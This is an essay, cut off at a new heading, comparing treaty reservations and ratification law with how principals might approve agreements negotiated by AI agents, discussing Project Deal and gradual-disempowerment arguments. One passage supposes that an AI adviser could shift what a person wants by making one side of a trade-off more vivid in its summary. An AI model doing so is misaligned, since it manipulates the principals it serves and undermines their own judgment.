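# Treaty reservations and package deals as a model for approving parts of AI-negotiated agreements

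## Approving an agreement that someone else negotiated

In international law, ratification is the act by which a state binds itself to a treaty that its representatives have already negotiated. Many treaties let a state join while rejecting some of the terms, through a unilateral statement called a reservation. Others are package deals, in which negotiators traded concessions on some terms for concessions on others, and a state must accept all the terms or stay out.

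Companies and public research agencies are developing AI systems that negotiate with one another on behalf of people and firms and bring back a finished agreement. Someone has to decide what those people and firms may then do with it. States have long been in the same position, since they regularly have to answer for texts that their envoys settled abroad.

### From negotiation to ratification

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title (convention, charter, protocol, agreement). This definition comes from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, which wrote down rules that states already followed in practice.

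The early steps commit a state to very little. Envoys first negotiate the text, usually carrying a document called full powers, in which their state names them as its representatives. Adoption then fixes the text's form and content. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, adoption generally takes the consent of the states that took part, but an international conference can adopt a text by a two-thirds vote, so a state may have voted against the text that is adopted. Authentication then makes the text definitive, usually when the representatives sign or initial it. After that, a state can only decide how to respond to the text and cannot rewrite a provision on its own.

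Where a treaty calls for ratification, signing it does not yet bind the state, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Signing entitles the state to ratify the treaty and obliges it, in good faith, to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, meaning its essential aim. Ratification then binds the state, and the gap between the two steps gives the government time to take the text to its parliament.

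A treaty may also let states that never signed it join by accession, and some states use "acceptance" or "approval" when their constitutions do not require the head of state to ratify. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Treaty state description*, these three steps have the same legal consequences as ratification, so "ratification" can refer to any of them.

Two-party and many-party treaties are negotiated in very different settings. A two-party treaty can be just an exchange of notes, in which one state sends a letter containing the text, the other repeats it in a reply, and each keeps the letter the other signed. Both sides know what they gave and to whom. A many-party treaty such as the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is open to most of the world. Dozens of governments bargained over it at once, and some states joined years later without having helped write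 it.

### Three possible answers, and what happens without a deal

A principal is a person, firm or state that has someone else negotiate on its behalf. A state is the principal of its diplomats, and a house seller is the principal of the estate agent. When the negotiator returns with a proposed agreement, the principal can accept all of it, reject all of it, or accept only part.

The first two answers depend on comparing the agreement with the no-deal outcome, which is what each party has if nothing is agreed. Suppose a bar earns an extra $400 a month by playing music until midnight, and the neighbor upstairs would put up with the noise for $250. If the law gives neighbors a right to quiet, the no-deal outcome is silence, and both are better off if the bar pays the neighbor between $250 and $400 to allow the music. If the law gives the bar a right to make noise, the no-deal outcome is music.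 The neighbor would pay at most about $250 to stop it and the bar would want at least $400, so they make no deal. The music plays under either rule, but the neighbor is paid only under the first.

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* argues that the outcome of bargaining by AI agents depends on each party's starting position. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, calls this the problem of the "default position". Lower transaction costs do not remove it. A poor farmer who needs cash now may sell a factory the right to pollute for very little. People also tend to ask far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it, so whoever starts with the right often keeps it. Krier concludes that a society has to choose its starting rights politically, before agents start bargaining. The same problem affects ratification, because a principal who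 cannot live with the no-deal outcome will approve almost any text.

Partial approval is harder to assess because it produces an agreement that the other side has never accepted. An employee's negotiator might bring back a higher salary and a clause against working for competitors. If the employee accepts the salary but strikes out the clause, the employer may not mind, or it may have offered the higher salary in exchange for that clause.

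### AI agents as negotiators

Proposals for AI negotiating agents, meaning AI systems that bargain with others on behalf of a principal, describe a process much like treaty-making. The principal talks openly with the agent, which reads the relevant documents and asks about whatever it is least sure of, to learn what the principal wants and how much. It then bargains with the other parties' agents. They may use a neutral mediating system, which can take in each side's private information without passing it on and search for deals that everyone would welcome. If an important question comes up that the agent cannot settle from what it knows, it asks the principal. Finally, it brings the principal a proposal and explains the trade-offs, including why a better deal would have been hard to get.

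Nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will serve a principal's deeper interests rather than offer whatever pleases the principal today. It is also mathematically impossible for a mediator's rules to make honesty the best policy for every party in every case without losing many good deals.

AI agents are attractive as negotiators because they could lower transaction costs, the time and money spent finding a counterpart, haggling and enforcing the result. These costs prevent many deals that would help both sides. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, envisions agents as "our faithful representatives", able to negotiate cheaply for people and to check that others keep their word. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) are more guarded in *The Coasean Singularity?*. They expect agents to cut the costs of searching and contracting, but also to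 bring congestion and new ways of obscuring prices, and they leave the net effect on welfare open. They also describe users as trading decision quality against effort. Approval complicates that trade, because each request to read and approve an agreement requires some of the effort the agent was supposed to save.

Agents already close deals, and businesses use them to negotiate supplier contracts at scale. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that firms are still working out how much authority to give the software. Car buyers can also use automated negotiation, through a company called CarEdge. In *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, Kern (2026) interviews the company's head and asks whether a dealer may refuse to deal with a customer's software at all.

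The best-documented trial is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Anthropic had its Claude model interview 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee's agent then got $100 to spend in an office marketplace, where the agents posted listings, made offers and counteroffers in ordinary language, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees handed over the actual goods afterwards.

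No agent went back to its human for approval. One participant's agent bought him the exact snowboard he already owned, which a single question to him would probably have prevented. Participants were still broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Anthropic noted in a footnote that the setup does not reflect how it thinks agents should work in the real world.

Anthropic itself has not settled how AI agents should negotiate for users. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, relays a Financial Times report that the company has been consulting law firms about agents that haggle over prices, settle customer-service disputes and negotiate pay. According to a person close to the company, one idea is to have the user sign a document that sets out the agent's assignment and the rules it must follow. Anthropic is also weighing how often an agent should check back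 with the user during a negotiation. It declined to comment on the report.

The signed document resembles a power of attorney or, in treaty law, full powers. A state can authorize its envoy to settle a text and still keep ratification for itself. A mandate for an AI agent could likewise authorize it to settle terms but not to give final approval, or it could authorize both, as the marketplace trial did.

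### Why the form of approval matters

Having an agent negotiate hardly matters for a $20 purchase, but it becomes a concern when agents handle a large share of the agreements that people live under. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems have also always depended on human work and thought, so they have had to keep people alive and fairly content. AI that replaces that work and thought weakens both people's ability to steer these systems and the systems' need to keep people content. Loss of influence in one system also spreads to others, because wealth can buy political influence, which can then be used to protect that wealth.

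Kulveit and colleagues say that this drift can occur even while each AI system does exactly what its user specified. Firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind firms that hand over more control, so even people who dislike the trend have reason to follow it. Voting and other formal procedures may survive but have less and less effect on outcomes.

One objection is that people do not want to lose their influence, and anyone with a faithful AI adviser could ask where things are heading and what to do about it. If enough people asked, they could agree on a remedy. This objection is serious and may be right, but it assumes that people have settled wishes for the adviser to follow. When a choice has a good side and a bad side, an adviser can shift what a person wants by making one side more vivid. This could easily happen in a summary of trade-offs attached to a proposed agreement.

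The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbor could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap enough. Krier is hopeful and thinks personal AI advocates could make it that cheap. For example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma would signal a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street, and each truck's agent would instantly decide whether to pay or go around. If a factory proposed to raise its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents would immediately band together and name a common price. People who have no influence today because organizing costs too much would gain some. The state would still have a role in Krier's account. Courts must enforce the deals, the law must rule out catastrophic risks that no price can cover, and public vouchers could pay for agents for people who cannot afford them.

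Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, considers the same idea and finds that it helps only at the margin, because firms and governments will have AI representatives too and can spend far more on them. Money already buys better lawyers, but companies still rely on human brains, so a person who sues one faces, at worst, the best human it can hire, and sometimes wins. Kulveit doubts that a cheap personal model would have that chance against a corporate system running at full power. Individuals would also find it harder to coordinate, since a company's agents can share information and pursue one goal, while the agents of a million people have a million sets of goals to reconcile. Kulveit would still prefer that people have representatives, but thinks they also need something like a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful.

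Much of this disagreement is about whether unequal computing power leads to unequal bargaining results. Krier expects the gap in computing power to close as the technology gets cheaper, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Kulveit expects the opposite, but admits that nobody has a good theory of how such differences affect a bargain. The marketplace trial gives Kulveit some support, since people with a weaker model got worse prices and did not notice, though the stakes were small and the traders were colleagues.

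Approval is one of the few points in this process where principals directly exercise their own judgment. In Krier's picture, it mostly happens at the start: people express their wishes once, keep them up to date, and let the agents run countless small transactions in the background. This is sensible for truck routes, but for a job, a lease or a settlement between a town and a factory, people will probably want to see the text first. It then matters which responses they are allowed to give. If they can only accept or reject the whole agreement, they have no leverage beyond the no-deal outcome. Letting them refuse single terms gives them finer control but risks undoing the package the agents negotiated.

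When an AI agent negotiates an agreement, should its principal be able to accept some terms and refuse others, as states often can with treaties? Would that give people a real choice, or would it mostly undermine bargains whose terms depend on one another?

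## How a treaty reservation works

States have refused single terms of treaties for well over a century. Detailed legal rules determine which terms a state may refuse and what agreement then remains between that state and each of the others. Most of these rules are in articles 19 to 23 of the 1969 Vienna Convention. According to its *Reservations to treaties*, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, took up the subject in 1993 because those articles were ambiguous on such basic points as which reservations are valid.

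The International Law Commission's *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011) came eighteen years later and runs to 630 pages with its commentary. Pellet (2012), the French lawyer who led the project, recalls in *The ILC Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* that he had promised a first draft within three or four years. The Guide is not itself binding. Some of its guidelines repeat rules that already bind every state, while others only recommend good practice or propose new law.

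### What counts as a reservation

Article 2 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980) defines a reservation as "a unilateral statement, however phrased or named", that a state makes when it signs or joins a treaty. In it, the state tries to exclude or modify the legal effect of certain provisions as they apply to itself.

"Unilateral" means that a state can make the statement without anyone else's agreement, although it usually needs such agreement before the statement takes effect. Several states may draft a statement together, but each still makes it individually. A statement that reduces a state's duties is a reservation even if the state calls it an understanding or a declaration.

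A state that makes a reservation on signing and ratifies later must confirm it in writing when it ratifies, and the reservation dates from then. A state normally cannot make a reservation after ratifying. The Commission would allow a late reservation only if the treaty provides for it or no other party opposes it within twelve months. Without such a limit, a state could join on full terms, watch how the others behave, and then drop any obligations it found burdensome.

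The definition depends on what the state is trying to do, whether or not it succeeds. A reservation that the law forbids is therefore still a reservation. Pellet considered this obvious but had to argue hard with several colleagues about it. He reasoned that people must decide that a statement is a reservation before they can test whether it is a valid one.

The words "certain provisions" proved too narrow, because states also make reservations that change how a whole treaty applies in some particular respect, for example by excluding one of their territories. The Commission accepted these reservations because they were common and hardly anyone objected to them in principle. It also counts a promise to meet an obligation in a different, supposedly equivalent way as a reservation, because the state is replacing the agreed obligation with its own version.

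All this applies to treaties among three or more parties. In a two-party treaty, a state that asks for a change after signature is proposing to renegotiate.

Under article 17 of the Vienna Convention, a state's consent to part of a treaty is effective only if the treaty permits it or the other parties agree. Reservations are an exception, with considerably looser rules in articles 19 to 23. A state can make a reservation even if the treaty does not mention reservations, and the other parties can accept it by not objecting.

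### Reservations and interpretative declarations

States also issue interpretative declarations, which explain what they take a treaty or one of its terms to mean. The Vienna Convention does not mention these, so the International Law Commission defined them. A declaration does not change the state's obligations and serves only as evidence that a court may consider when interpreting the text. A state can normally make one at any time, and other states' silence does not count as approval.

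These looser rules give governments a reason to pass off a reservation as a declaration, particularly when a treaty prohibits reservations. The Commission would therefore determine what legal effect the state wants by reading the statement in good faith and giving its words their ordinary meaning. The label is some indication of that intent but does not settle it. If the state agrees to join only on the condition that a term has the meaning the state gives it, the rules on reservations apply.

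A Swiss case shows how hard it can be to tell an interpretative declaration from a reservation. When Switzerland joined the European Convention on Human Rights in 1974, it attached what it called an interpretative declaration on the right to a fair hearing by an independent court. It considered the right to be intended only to give judges ultimate control over the decisions of public authorities. Some years later, a police board in Lausanne fined Marlène Belilos for taking part in an unauthorized demonstration. She denied having been there, but the higher courts that could review the board's decision could not rehear the facts. The Swiss declaration was worded as just an explanation of what "fair hearing" meant, but in practice it kept a class of penalties away from full trial by a judge.

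In *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights treated Switzerland's declaration as a reservation, even though it was labelled an interpretation. The Swiss government had itself argued for this, because a mere interpretation would not have protected it against the complaint. The European Convention forbids reservations of a general character and requires each one to include a brief statement of the national law concerned. The court held the Swiss reservation invalid because it was too vague and lacked that statement.

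### From unanimous consent to the 1951 opinion

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a state could usually join a treaty with a reservation only if every other party accepted the reservation. Lawyers reasoned as they would about a contract, treating the reservation as if the state had proposed it during the negotiations. According to a later report to the International Law Commission, consent alone decided what became of a reservation under this system, and its content hardly mattered. States in the Americas had begun to use a looser system before the Second World War.

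The unanimity rule became difficult to apply with the Genocide Convention of 1948, which had no article on reservations. Several states made reservations and others objected, so the UN Secretary-General, who kept the official record of parties, needed to know which states to count. In November 1950 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a state could be a party while keeping a reservation that some parties rejected and others accepted. It also asked what effect the reservation would then have between that state and each of the two groups.

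The International Court of Justice answered in its *Advisory Opinion on Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* (1951), which began by conceding much to the old unanimity rule. A treaty cannot bind a state without its consent, so a reservation cannot take effect against a state that has not agreed to it. One party also may not undermine the purpose of a text that all the parties negotiated together. The judges said that the contractual idea behind the rule was "of undisputed value as a principle".

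They then gave reasons for applying it less strictly. The United Nations meant the Genocide Convention for the whole world, and governments were already making more reservations and accepting them silently more often. The General Assembly had approved the final text unanimously, but only after settling its parts by majority votes. A state that lost one of those votes might need a reservation to join. The missing article on reservations proved little, since the drafters may have left it out to avoid inviting them. Some delegates had also announced, just before the text was adopted, that their governments could join only with reservations.

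The most important step in the Court's reasoning was its view that states join the Genocide Convention to pursue a shared humanitarian aim, not interests of their own. For the Court, it therefore made no sense to speak of individual advantages or of a balance between rights and duties. The humanitarian aim calls for as many members as possible, so the parties can hardly have wanted an objection to a minor reservation to shut a state out. Nor can they have wanted to give up that aim to gain more members. The Court concluded that the convention's purpose limits both the freedom to make reservations and the freedom to object to them.

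The International Court of Justice answered, by seven votes to five, that a state can be a party to the convention even if some parties reject its reservation, provided that the reservation is compatible with the convention's object and purpose. The court left each party to judge compatibility for itself, so one party may treat the reserving state as a party to the convention while another does not.

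Four of the dissenters, Judges Guerrero, McNair, Read and Hsu Mo, wrote a joint opinion defending the integrity of the text. In a passage Pellet quotes, they denied that "universality at any price" should come first. They cared more that states accept common obligations and keep step with one another. They thought it better to lose a state that insisted on changing the terms despite objections than to impose that state on parties that had accepted everything. They also found no authority for the majority's test and doubted that it could give consistent answers about who was a party. Judge Alvarez dissented separately.

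The dissenters were right that the test would be hard to apply, but the majority has the stronger argument when it comes to the number of states involved. Nearly 200 states may now want to join a treaty, and Pellet calls the unanimity rule "extremely crippling" in such a world because any one of them could keep any other out.

The majority's central argument, however, was narrower than the rule it eventually produced. The judges relaxed the consent requirement for a treaty in which they thought no state had traded anything. The Commission resisted the change for about a decade, then adopted it for treaties in general. In 1966 it found insufficient reason to distinguish between kinds of many-party treaty, except those concluded among a small number of states. The Vienna Convention followed the Commission, so a rule designed for a treaty declaring humanitarian principles now also covers treaties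 full of mutual concessions.

Pellet defends this by arguing that the Vienna rules are only defaults. Negotiators who dislike them can write their own, and no category of treaty has developed a special regime, which suggests to him that negotiators are content. That is some evidence, but a treaty can also lack a clause on reservations because its drafters could not agree on one or preferred not to raise the subject, as may have happened in 1948.

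### The sequence from article 19 to article 23

Suppose a treaty sends disputes between its parties to an international court. State A ratifies the treaty with a reservation that replaces the court with an arbitration panel.

Under article 19, A may not make this reservation if the treaty prohibits it, if the treaty allows only specified reservations and this is not one of them, or if the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Under article 23, A must put the reservation in writing and communicate it to the other parties and to every state entitled to become one.

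Article 20 then determines who must accept the reservation. If the treaty expressly authorizes it, no one needs to accept it. If only a few states negotiated the treaty, and each agreed on the understanding that all would apply the whole treaty, every party must accept. If the treaty founds an international organization, the competent organ of that organization must accept. In every other case, A joins the treaty as soon as one other state has accepted its reservation.

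A state usually accepts a reservation by not objecting within twelve months of being notified of it. A state that joins the treaty later can object until the day it joins. A state can withdraw an objection at any time, but the Commission does not let it withdraw an acceptance, even one given by silence. These rules avoid long delays, but a foreign ministry with too few lawyers to study every notice will accept reservations it has never really considered.

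States that do react can make two main kinds of objection. An ordinary objection leaves the treaty in force between the objecting state and the reserving state. A maximum objection prevents the treaty from coming into force between them, and the objecting state has to declare this intention definitely and in time. In the example, B says nothing, C makes an ordinary objection and D makes a maximum objection.

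| Response to A's reservation | Is the treaty in force with A? | Where the treaty sends disputes with A |
|---|---|---|
| B is silent for twelve months | Yes | To the arbitration panel |
| C makes an ordinary objection | Yes | Nowhere, since neither the court clause nor A's version applies |
| D makes a maximum objection | No | Nowhere, since they have no treaty |

B, C and D still take their disputes with one another to the court, because under article 21 a reservation doesn't change the treaty's terms among the other parties. In this respect, a treaty with 150 parties works like 11,175 separate agreements between pairs of states, and one state's reservation can affect at most 149 of them.

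C has lost the court despite objecting, but it has avoided the panel. If A had struck out the court clause without replacing it, C would have ended up in the same position as B, which stayed silent, with no court and no panel. C cannot hold A to the original clause, because a state that makes a valid reservation does not have to perform the treaty without it.

So an ordinary objection to a plain exclusion mostly expresses disapproval. It may still be useful, since a government that has to explain itself sometimes narrows or withdraws its reservation. The International Law Commission's *Reservations to Treaties*, the report that presented the Guide, calls this informal exchange the "reservations dialogue", and the Commission encourages it.

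A maximum objection is stronger, but the objector also loses every other term of the treaty. The Guide also allows an intermediate option, the counter-exclusion, in which the objector responds by excluding further, linked terms.

Under Article 22, a state may withdraw its reservation at any time without the consent of the states that accepted it. Once another state receives notice of the withdrawal, the original clause applies in full between the two.

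### The object-and-purpose test

Most disputes about whether a reservation is allowed concern the last bar in article 19, incompatibility with the treaty's object and purpose. The Vienna Convention does not define "object and purpose", and Pellet calls the notion "impenetrable" even after years of work on it. Under the International Law Commission's test, a reservation is incompatible if it affects an essential element of the treaty that is necessary to its general tenor, in a way that impairs the treaty's reason for existing. One identifies that reason from the treaty's terms in context, especially the title and preamble. The drafting history and the parties' later practice can also help.

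A reservation can fail because its scope is too unclear for the other parties to sensibly accept or reject it. Mauritania joined the UN convention on discrimination against women but accepted only the parts "not contrary to Islamic sharia". Denmark objected that such a reservation had unlimited scope and undefined character. The Commission agreed that the problem was the vagueness, not the religious source of the law. A state creates the same problem when it reserves everything contrary to its constitution without naming the provisions it has in mind.

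More precise reservations raise harder questions. In March 2025 Sudan sued the United Arab Emirates before the International Court of Justice for alleged violations of the Genocide Convention. *Sudan v. United Arab Emirates* (Manfield, 2025) presents the case as a question of substance or procedure. The Emirates had made a reservation to article IX, which lets one party bring another before the Court. In May 2025 the Court held that it plainly lacked jurisdiction because of the reservation and removed the case from its list.

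This followed from the Court's earlier view that such a reservation removes a forum but leaves the duty not to commit genocide intact. That reasoning is sound, but a duty protects people less when nobody can bring the offender to court. In a similar case in 2006, five judges wrote separately that a reservation to article IX was not self-evidently compatible with the convention, and that the Court should reconsider the point. The Guide takes a middle position, under which a state may usually exclude a clause on settling disputes unless that clause is essential to the treaty's reason for existing.

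Each party to a treaty may apply the test to a reservation for itself. So may a court with jurisdiction over a dispute, and so may the expert committees that monitor some treaties. They may reach different conclusions, and only a court's finding is likely to bind the parties. Legal scholars have long disagreed about the effect of a reservation that defeats the treaty's purpose. Some hold that it is void whatever other states think of it, while others look mainly at whether states accepted it. The International Law Commission sided with the first group on the main point, holding that individual acceptance cannot make a forbidden reservation valid. Otherwise, as an earlier Commission draft explains, two states could agree between themselves to undo the core of a treaty, which the Vienna Convention forbids them to do by any other means.

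A treaty made up of many interdependent rights and duties is harder still, and the Guide has a separate guideline for it.

### Reciprocity and where it fails

Under article 21, a reservation that frees A from a duty towards B also frees B from the same duty towards A, to the same extent.

Parisi and Ševčenko (2003), in *Treaty Reservations and the Economics of Article 21(1) of the Vienna Convention*, argue that this reciprocity restrains states from making reservations. A simple calculation shows why it might. Suppose that two states promise to treat each other's injured travelers free of charge. Each state spends 3 on providing care and values the care its own travelers receive at 5, so each gains 2 if both keep the promise. If a state could exempt only itself, it would gain 5 and the other would lose 3, so each would be tempted to do so. Reciprocity removes the temptation because a state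 that makes the reservation also loses the care for its own travelers, and ends up with 0 instead of 2.

In general, suppose a state gains *b* when the other side performs a term and loses *c* when it performs the term itself. Because reservations are reciprocal, the state gets *b* − *c* if it accepts the term and nothing if it makes a reservation. It therefore makes a reservation only if *c* is larger than *b*, meaning that the term is a bad deal for it even when everyone complies.

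This restraint depends on the two sides being in similar positions. A tourist destination whose own citizens seldom travel might spend 3 on treating visitors and gain only 1 from the care its citizens receive abroad. A reservation would improve its result from −2 to 0, even though the other state would then be free to refuse its citizens the same care. Reciprocity also covers only the clause being reserved. If the destination had agreed to provide free medical care in exchange for landing rights elsewhere in the treaty, its reservation would cancel the care on both sides and leave it with the landing rights.

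Reciprocity does not restrain reservations to human rights treaties. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it reserved the right to execute people for crimes they had committed before the age of eighteen. This did not permit other states to do the same, either to Americans or to their own citizens. Governments owe these duties to the people under their power, so a foreign government's reservation is no reason to release them. The International Law Commission therefore provides that a reservation leaves the other parties' duties unchanged where the nature of the obligation rules out reciprocity.

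Some human rights lawyers conclude that these treaties need their own rules. Pellet disagrees sharply. He points out that environmental treaties and treaties on uniform private law also contain duties that states do not owe to any one partner. He also points out that the flexible system began with a human rights treaty, and that the Court adopted the system partly because that treaty lacked reciprocity. In his view, reciprocity has no effect where duties are not reciprocal, and the remaining rules apply as usual.

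This is convincing as a point of law, but it leaves open what else would deter a government from making a reservation. A state that opts out of a human rights duty loses nothing under the treaty in return, and the other parties have little practical reason to put diplomatic effort into an objection. That leaves the object-and-purpose test as the main limit on reservations, so the consequences of failing it matter a great deal.

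### What happens to a state whose reservation is invalid

An invalid reservation has no legal effect, but that does not settle whether the state that made it has joined the treaty. The state might be outside the treaty, because it agreed to join only on its own terms. It might be a party to everything except the term it refused, which in effect gives it the forbidden reservation. Or it might be a party to the whole treaty, including that term. Lawyers call this severing the reservation.

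The European Court of Human Rights severed Switzerland's reservation in *Belilos*. The judges had no doubt that Switzerland was bound, and considered itself bound, by the European Convention on Human Rights whether or not the reservation was valid. Without the reservation, the applicant, Belilos, had been entitled to a full hearing before an independent court, so Switzerland lost. Some Swiss politicians were angry enough to propose leaving the Convention, and their motion failed in the upper house of parliament by one vote.

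*Loizidou v. Turkey* (1995) went further, because this time the state protested. Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot, complained that Turkish forces kept her from her property in northern Cyprus. Turkey had accepted the European Court's jurisdiction only for events on its national territory, a restriction attached to a separate declaration rather than a reservation in the strict sense. It argued that if the judges struck out the restriction, its whole acceptance would be invalid too. The judges struck out the restriction but kept the acceptance in force. They reasoned that other governments had disputed the restriction from the start, and that Turkey had taken a risk, since it must have known from the Court's earlier cases that the restriction might not survive. They also held that what Turkey's lawyers said about its intentions after the case began could not undo its original decision to accept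 the Court's jurisdiction.

Between the two judgments, the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, applied similar reasoning to states all over the world. In its General Comment 24 (1994), it said that the Covenant was not a set of exchanges between states, so states' objections were a poor guide to whether a reservation was valid. The Committee would have to decide that itself, using legal principles. If it found a reservation invalid, the Covenant would normally apply to the state without the reservation.

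The United States replied in 1995 that its reservations were an integral part of its consent and could not be severed, and that if any proved ineffective, its whole ratification might be void. This position had a constitutional basis, because a president can ratify a treaty only with the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate had approved the Covenant with those reservations attached, so severing one would commit the country to a text the Senate had never accepted.

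Britain maintained that a state whose reservation was fundamentally incompatible with a treaty had not become a party unless it withdrew the reservation. It could imagine severing the reservation in some cases, but the disputed term would then have to be removed along with it, since a treaty can create only those obligations that a state has expressly recognized.

These objections show a tension in the Committee's approach, which used a state's general wish to join a treaty to override its specific refusal of one term. But the American position would let a government be treated as a party for years and then, when challenged, say that it might never have been one. The British alternative, which removes the term along with the reservation, gives the state the exemption that the treaty forbids.

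Guideline 4.5.3 of the International Law Commission's Guide is a compromise. Whether a state with an invalid reservation is a party to the treaty depends on that state's own intention. If it has not expressed an intention, and none is otherwise clear, it counts as a party without the benefit of its reservation. It may declare at any time that it does not wish to be bound without the reservation, but if a monitoring committee has called the reservation invalid, it should do so within twelve months.

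According to CILJ's *Habemus guidam*, the prevalent view in common-law countries seems to be that a reservation is an essential condition of a state's consent, so if the reservation is invalid, the state is presumed not to have agreed to the treaty. The guideline reverses that presumption. The International Law Commission knew that it was partly making new law, as a member pointed out during its debate on the commentary. A guideline that goes beyond existing law can persuade states but not bind them.

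A state in this position has said that it wants to join the treaty and that it refuses one of the terms. These cannot both stand, so any default rule has to discard one of them. The objection that severing the reservation ignores the state's will therefore applies equally to treating the state as an outsider. A state can easily protect itself by writing into its ratification that it will not be a party without its reservation, which settles the matter under the guideline. This puts the burden on the government that caused the uncertainty and knows best what it wants.

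The guideline is also more lenient toward states than the judgments that inspired it. The European Court would not consider statements Turkey made about its intentions after the case had begun, whereas guideline 4.5.3 lets a state declare its intentions late and still avoid being bound. The other parties, and the people whose rights are at stake, therefore cannot rely on a commitment that the state may disown when it becomes inconvenient.

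The case is weaker in how it treats silence. The rule that other parties accept a reservation if they don't object within twelve months also turns silence into consent, but those parties accept only a smaller commitment from someone else. Under guideline 4.5.3, silence can bind a state to a duty it refused in writing. That is fair to a government with a legal department, a year to think and an acceptable alternative to membership. It is harder to defend for a party that never learns its refusal has failed, or that depends too much on the rest of the agreement to walk away.

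## Partial approval of a two-party agreement

The rules on reservations apply to treaties with three or more parties, but most deals that AI agents now close have only two, such as a buyer and a seller or a firm and its supplier. A state that refuses one term of a multiparty treaty can usually still join, because only one other state needs to accept its reservation. In a two-party deal, if the other party rejects the change, there is no agreement.

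### Why the reservation rules stop at two parties

Guideline 1.6.1 of the Commission's Guide excludes two-party treaties from the scheme. It covers a statement that a state makes after signing such a treaty but before the treaty enters into force, to get the other party to modify the text. Whatever the state calls it, this statement "does not constitute a reservation", according to the final wording reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011). Commenting on an earlier draft, the International Law Commission (1999) described such a statement as a proposal to amend the treaty or an offer to renegotiate it.

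A reservation and an offer to renegotiate both need somebody's acceptance, but the Commission distinguished them by their effects. When states accept a reservation to a many-party treaty, the text stays the same and only its application to the reserving state changes. When a state accepts its partner's change to a two-party treaty, the text changes for both. A many-party treaty can survive an objection to a reservation, but a two-party treaty fails if one side refuses the other's change. Legal writers agree that the other side must consent expressly, so a state cannot treat twelve months of silence as consent.

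Roberto Ago, who presided over the 1969 conference that adopted the Vienna Convention, said he had learned as a law student that a reservation to a two-party treaty was a contradiction in terms. Governments, especially the United States, have used the word anyway. By one count the Commission cites, the US Senate attached conditions to 115 two-party treaties between 1795 and 1990. When the Commission asked states whether they made such reservations, only the United States answered yes. Germany replied that a state making such a reservation refuses the treaty as drafted and offers a different one.

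American practice fits the German description. Each time the United States wanted to change a two-party agreement, it asked its partner to agree to the change. No partner objected to this in principle, and some proposed changes of their own. Napoleon accepted the Senate's modification of an 1800 peace treaty but attached a condition, which the Senate accepted. An 1850 convention with Switzerland went through three rounds of amendments, and the two countries exchanged ratifications five years after signing it.

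### The Jay Treaty

The Commission's oldest example is the Jay Treaty. In 1794 Britain was at war with France, and its navy was seizing American merchant ships. President George Washington sent John Jay, the chief justice, to London to settle this and several older disputes. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Senate Approves the 1795 Jay Treaty* (2026), the senators who favored the mission feared a fight over Jay's instructions, so they left them to the president, on the understanding that the Senate would judge the resulting treaty. Jay signed it on November 19, 1794.

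Article XII admitted American ships to the British West Indies, but only those of seventy tons or less, according to Mount Vernon's *Jay Treaty*. In return, the United States was to stop American ships from carrying molasses, sugar, coffee, cocoa or cotton from the islands, or from its own ports, to any other part of the world. Few senators liked the treaty, and most objected to this article in particular.

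Senator Aaron Burr proposed sending the whole treaty back for renegotiation and lost by 20 votes to 10. On June 24, 1795, the Senate approved the treaty by the same margin, exactly the two-thirds it needed. The Senate required the two countries to add an article suspending the part of article XII on the West Indian trade as a condition of its approval.

This was new. As the Council on Foreign Relations notes, governments of the time considered a treaty binding unless the envoy had strayed materially from his instructions, and no one seriously argued that Jay had. Edmund Randolph, the secretary of state, did not know how to proceed. He wondered whether the Senate meant to vote again on the added article, whether Washington could ratify before Britain had answered, and how suspending article XII would affect all the articles after the tenth.

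Randolph's last worry came from the treaty's final article, which made the first ten articles permanent and set most of the others to run for twelve years. Article XII was due to expire two years after Britain's war ended. If the two countries then failed to agree on new arrangements for the West Indian trade, everything except the first ten articles would lapse as well. By removing Article XII, the Senate had removed a term that partly determined how long the treaty's other commercial articles would last.

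Washington included the new article in his ratification of the treaty on August 14 and decided he did not need to ask the Senate again. Jay wrote to Washington on September 4 that he expected Britain to agree, and advised leaving any further changes until the treaty was final. George III's ratification, printed in Quebec with the *Treaty of Amity, Commerce, and Navigation*, describes the added article as an American proposal to which the king was "willing to consent". The two sides exchanged ratifications in London on October 28, 1795. John Quincy Adams, who arrived two weeks later, reported that the British had accepted the article without difficulty. A later edition of the *Treaty of Amity, Commerce and Navigation* dates the expiry of Articles 11 to 27 to October 28, 1807, so they lasted the full twelve years.

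Britain probably agreed so easily because the Senate's suspension removed both the access that Britain had granted and the shipping ban that the United States had given in return. If the Senate had tried to keep the access and drop the ban, it would have been asking Britain to grant the access for nothing.

In other cases, Britain rejected the Senate's amendments to an 1803 convention on the Canadian border and an 1824 convention against the slave trade, and neither convention entered into force. It also refused the Senate's changes to a 1900 treaty on the Panama Canal, so the two countries had to negotiate a new one.

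### Acceptance with changes as a counter-offer

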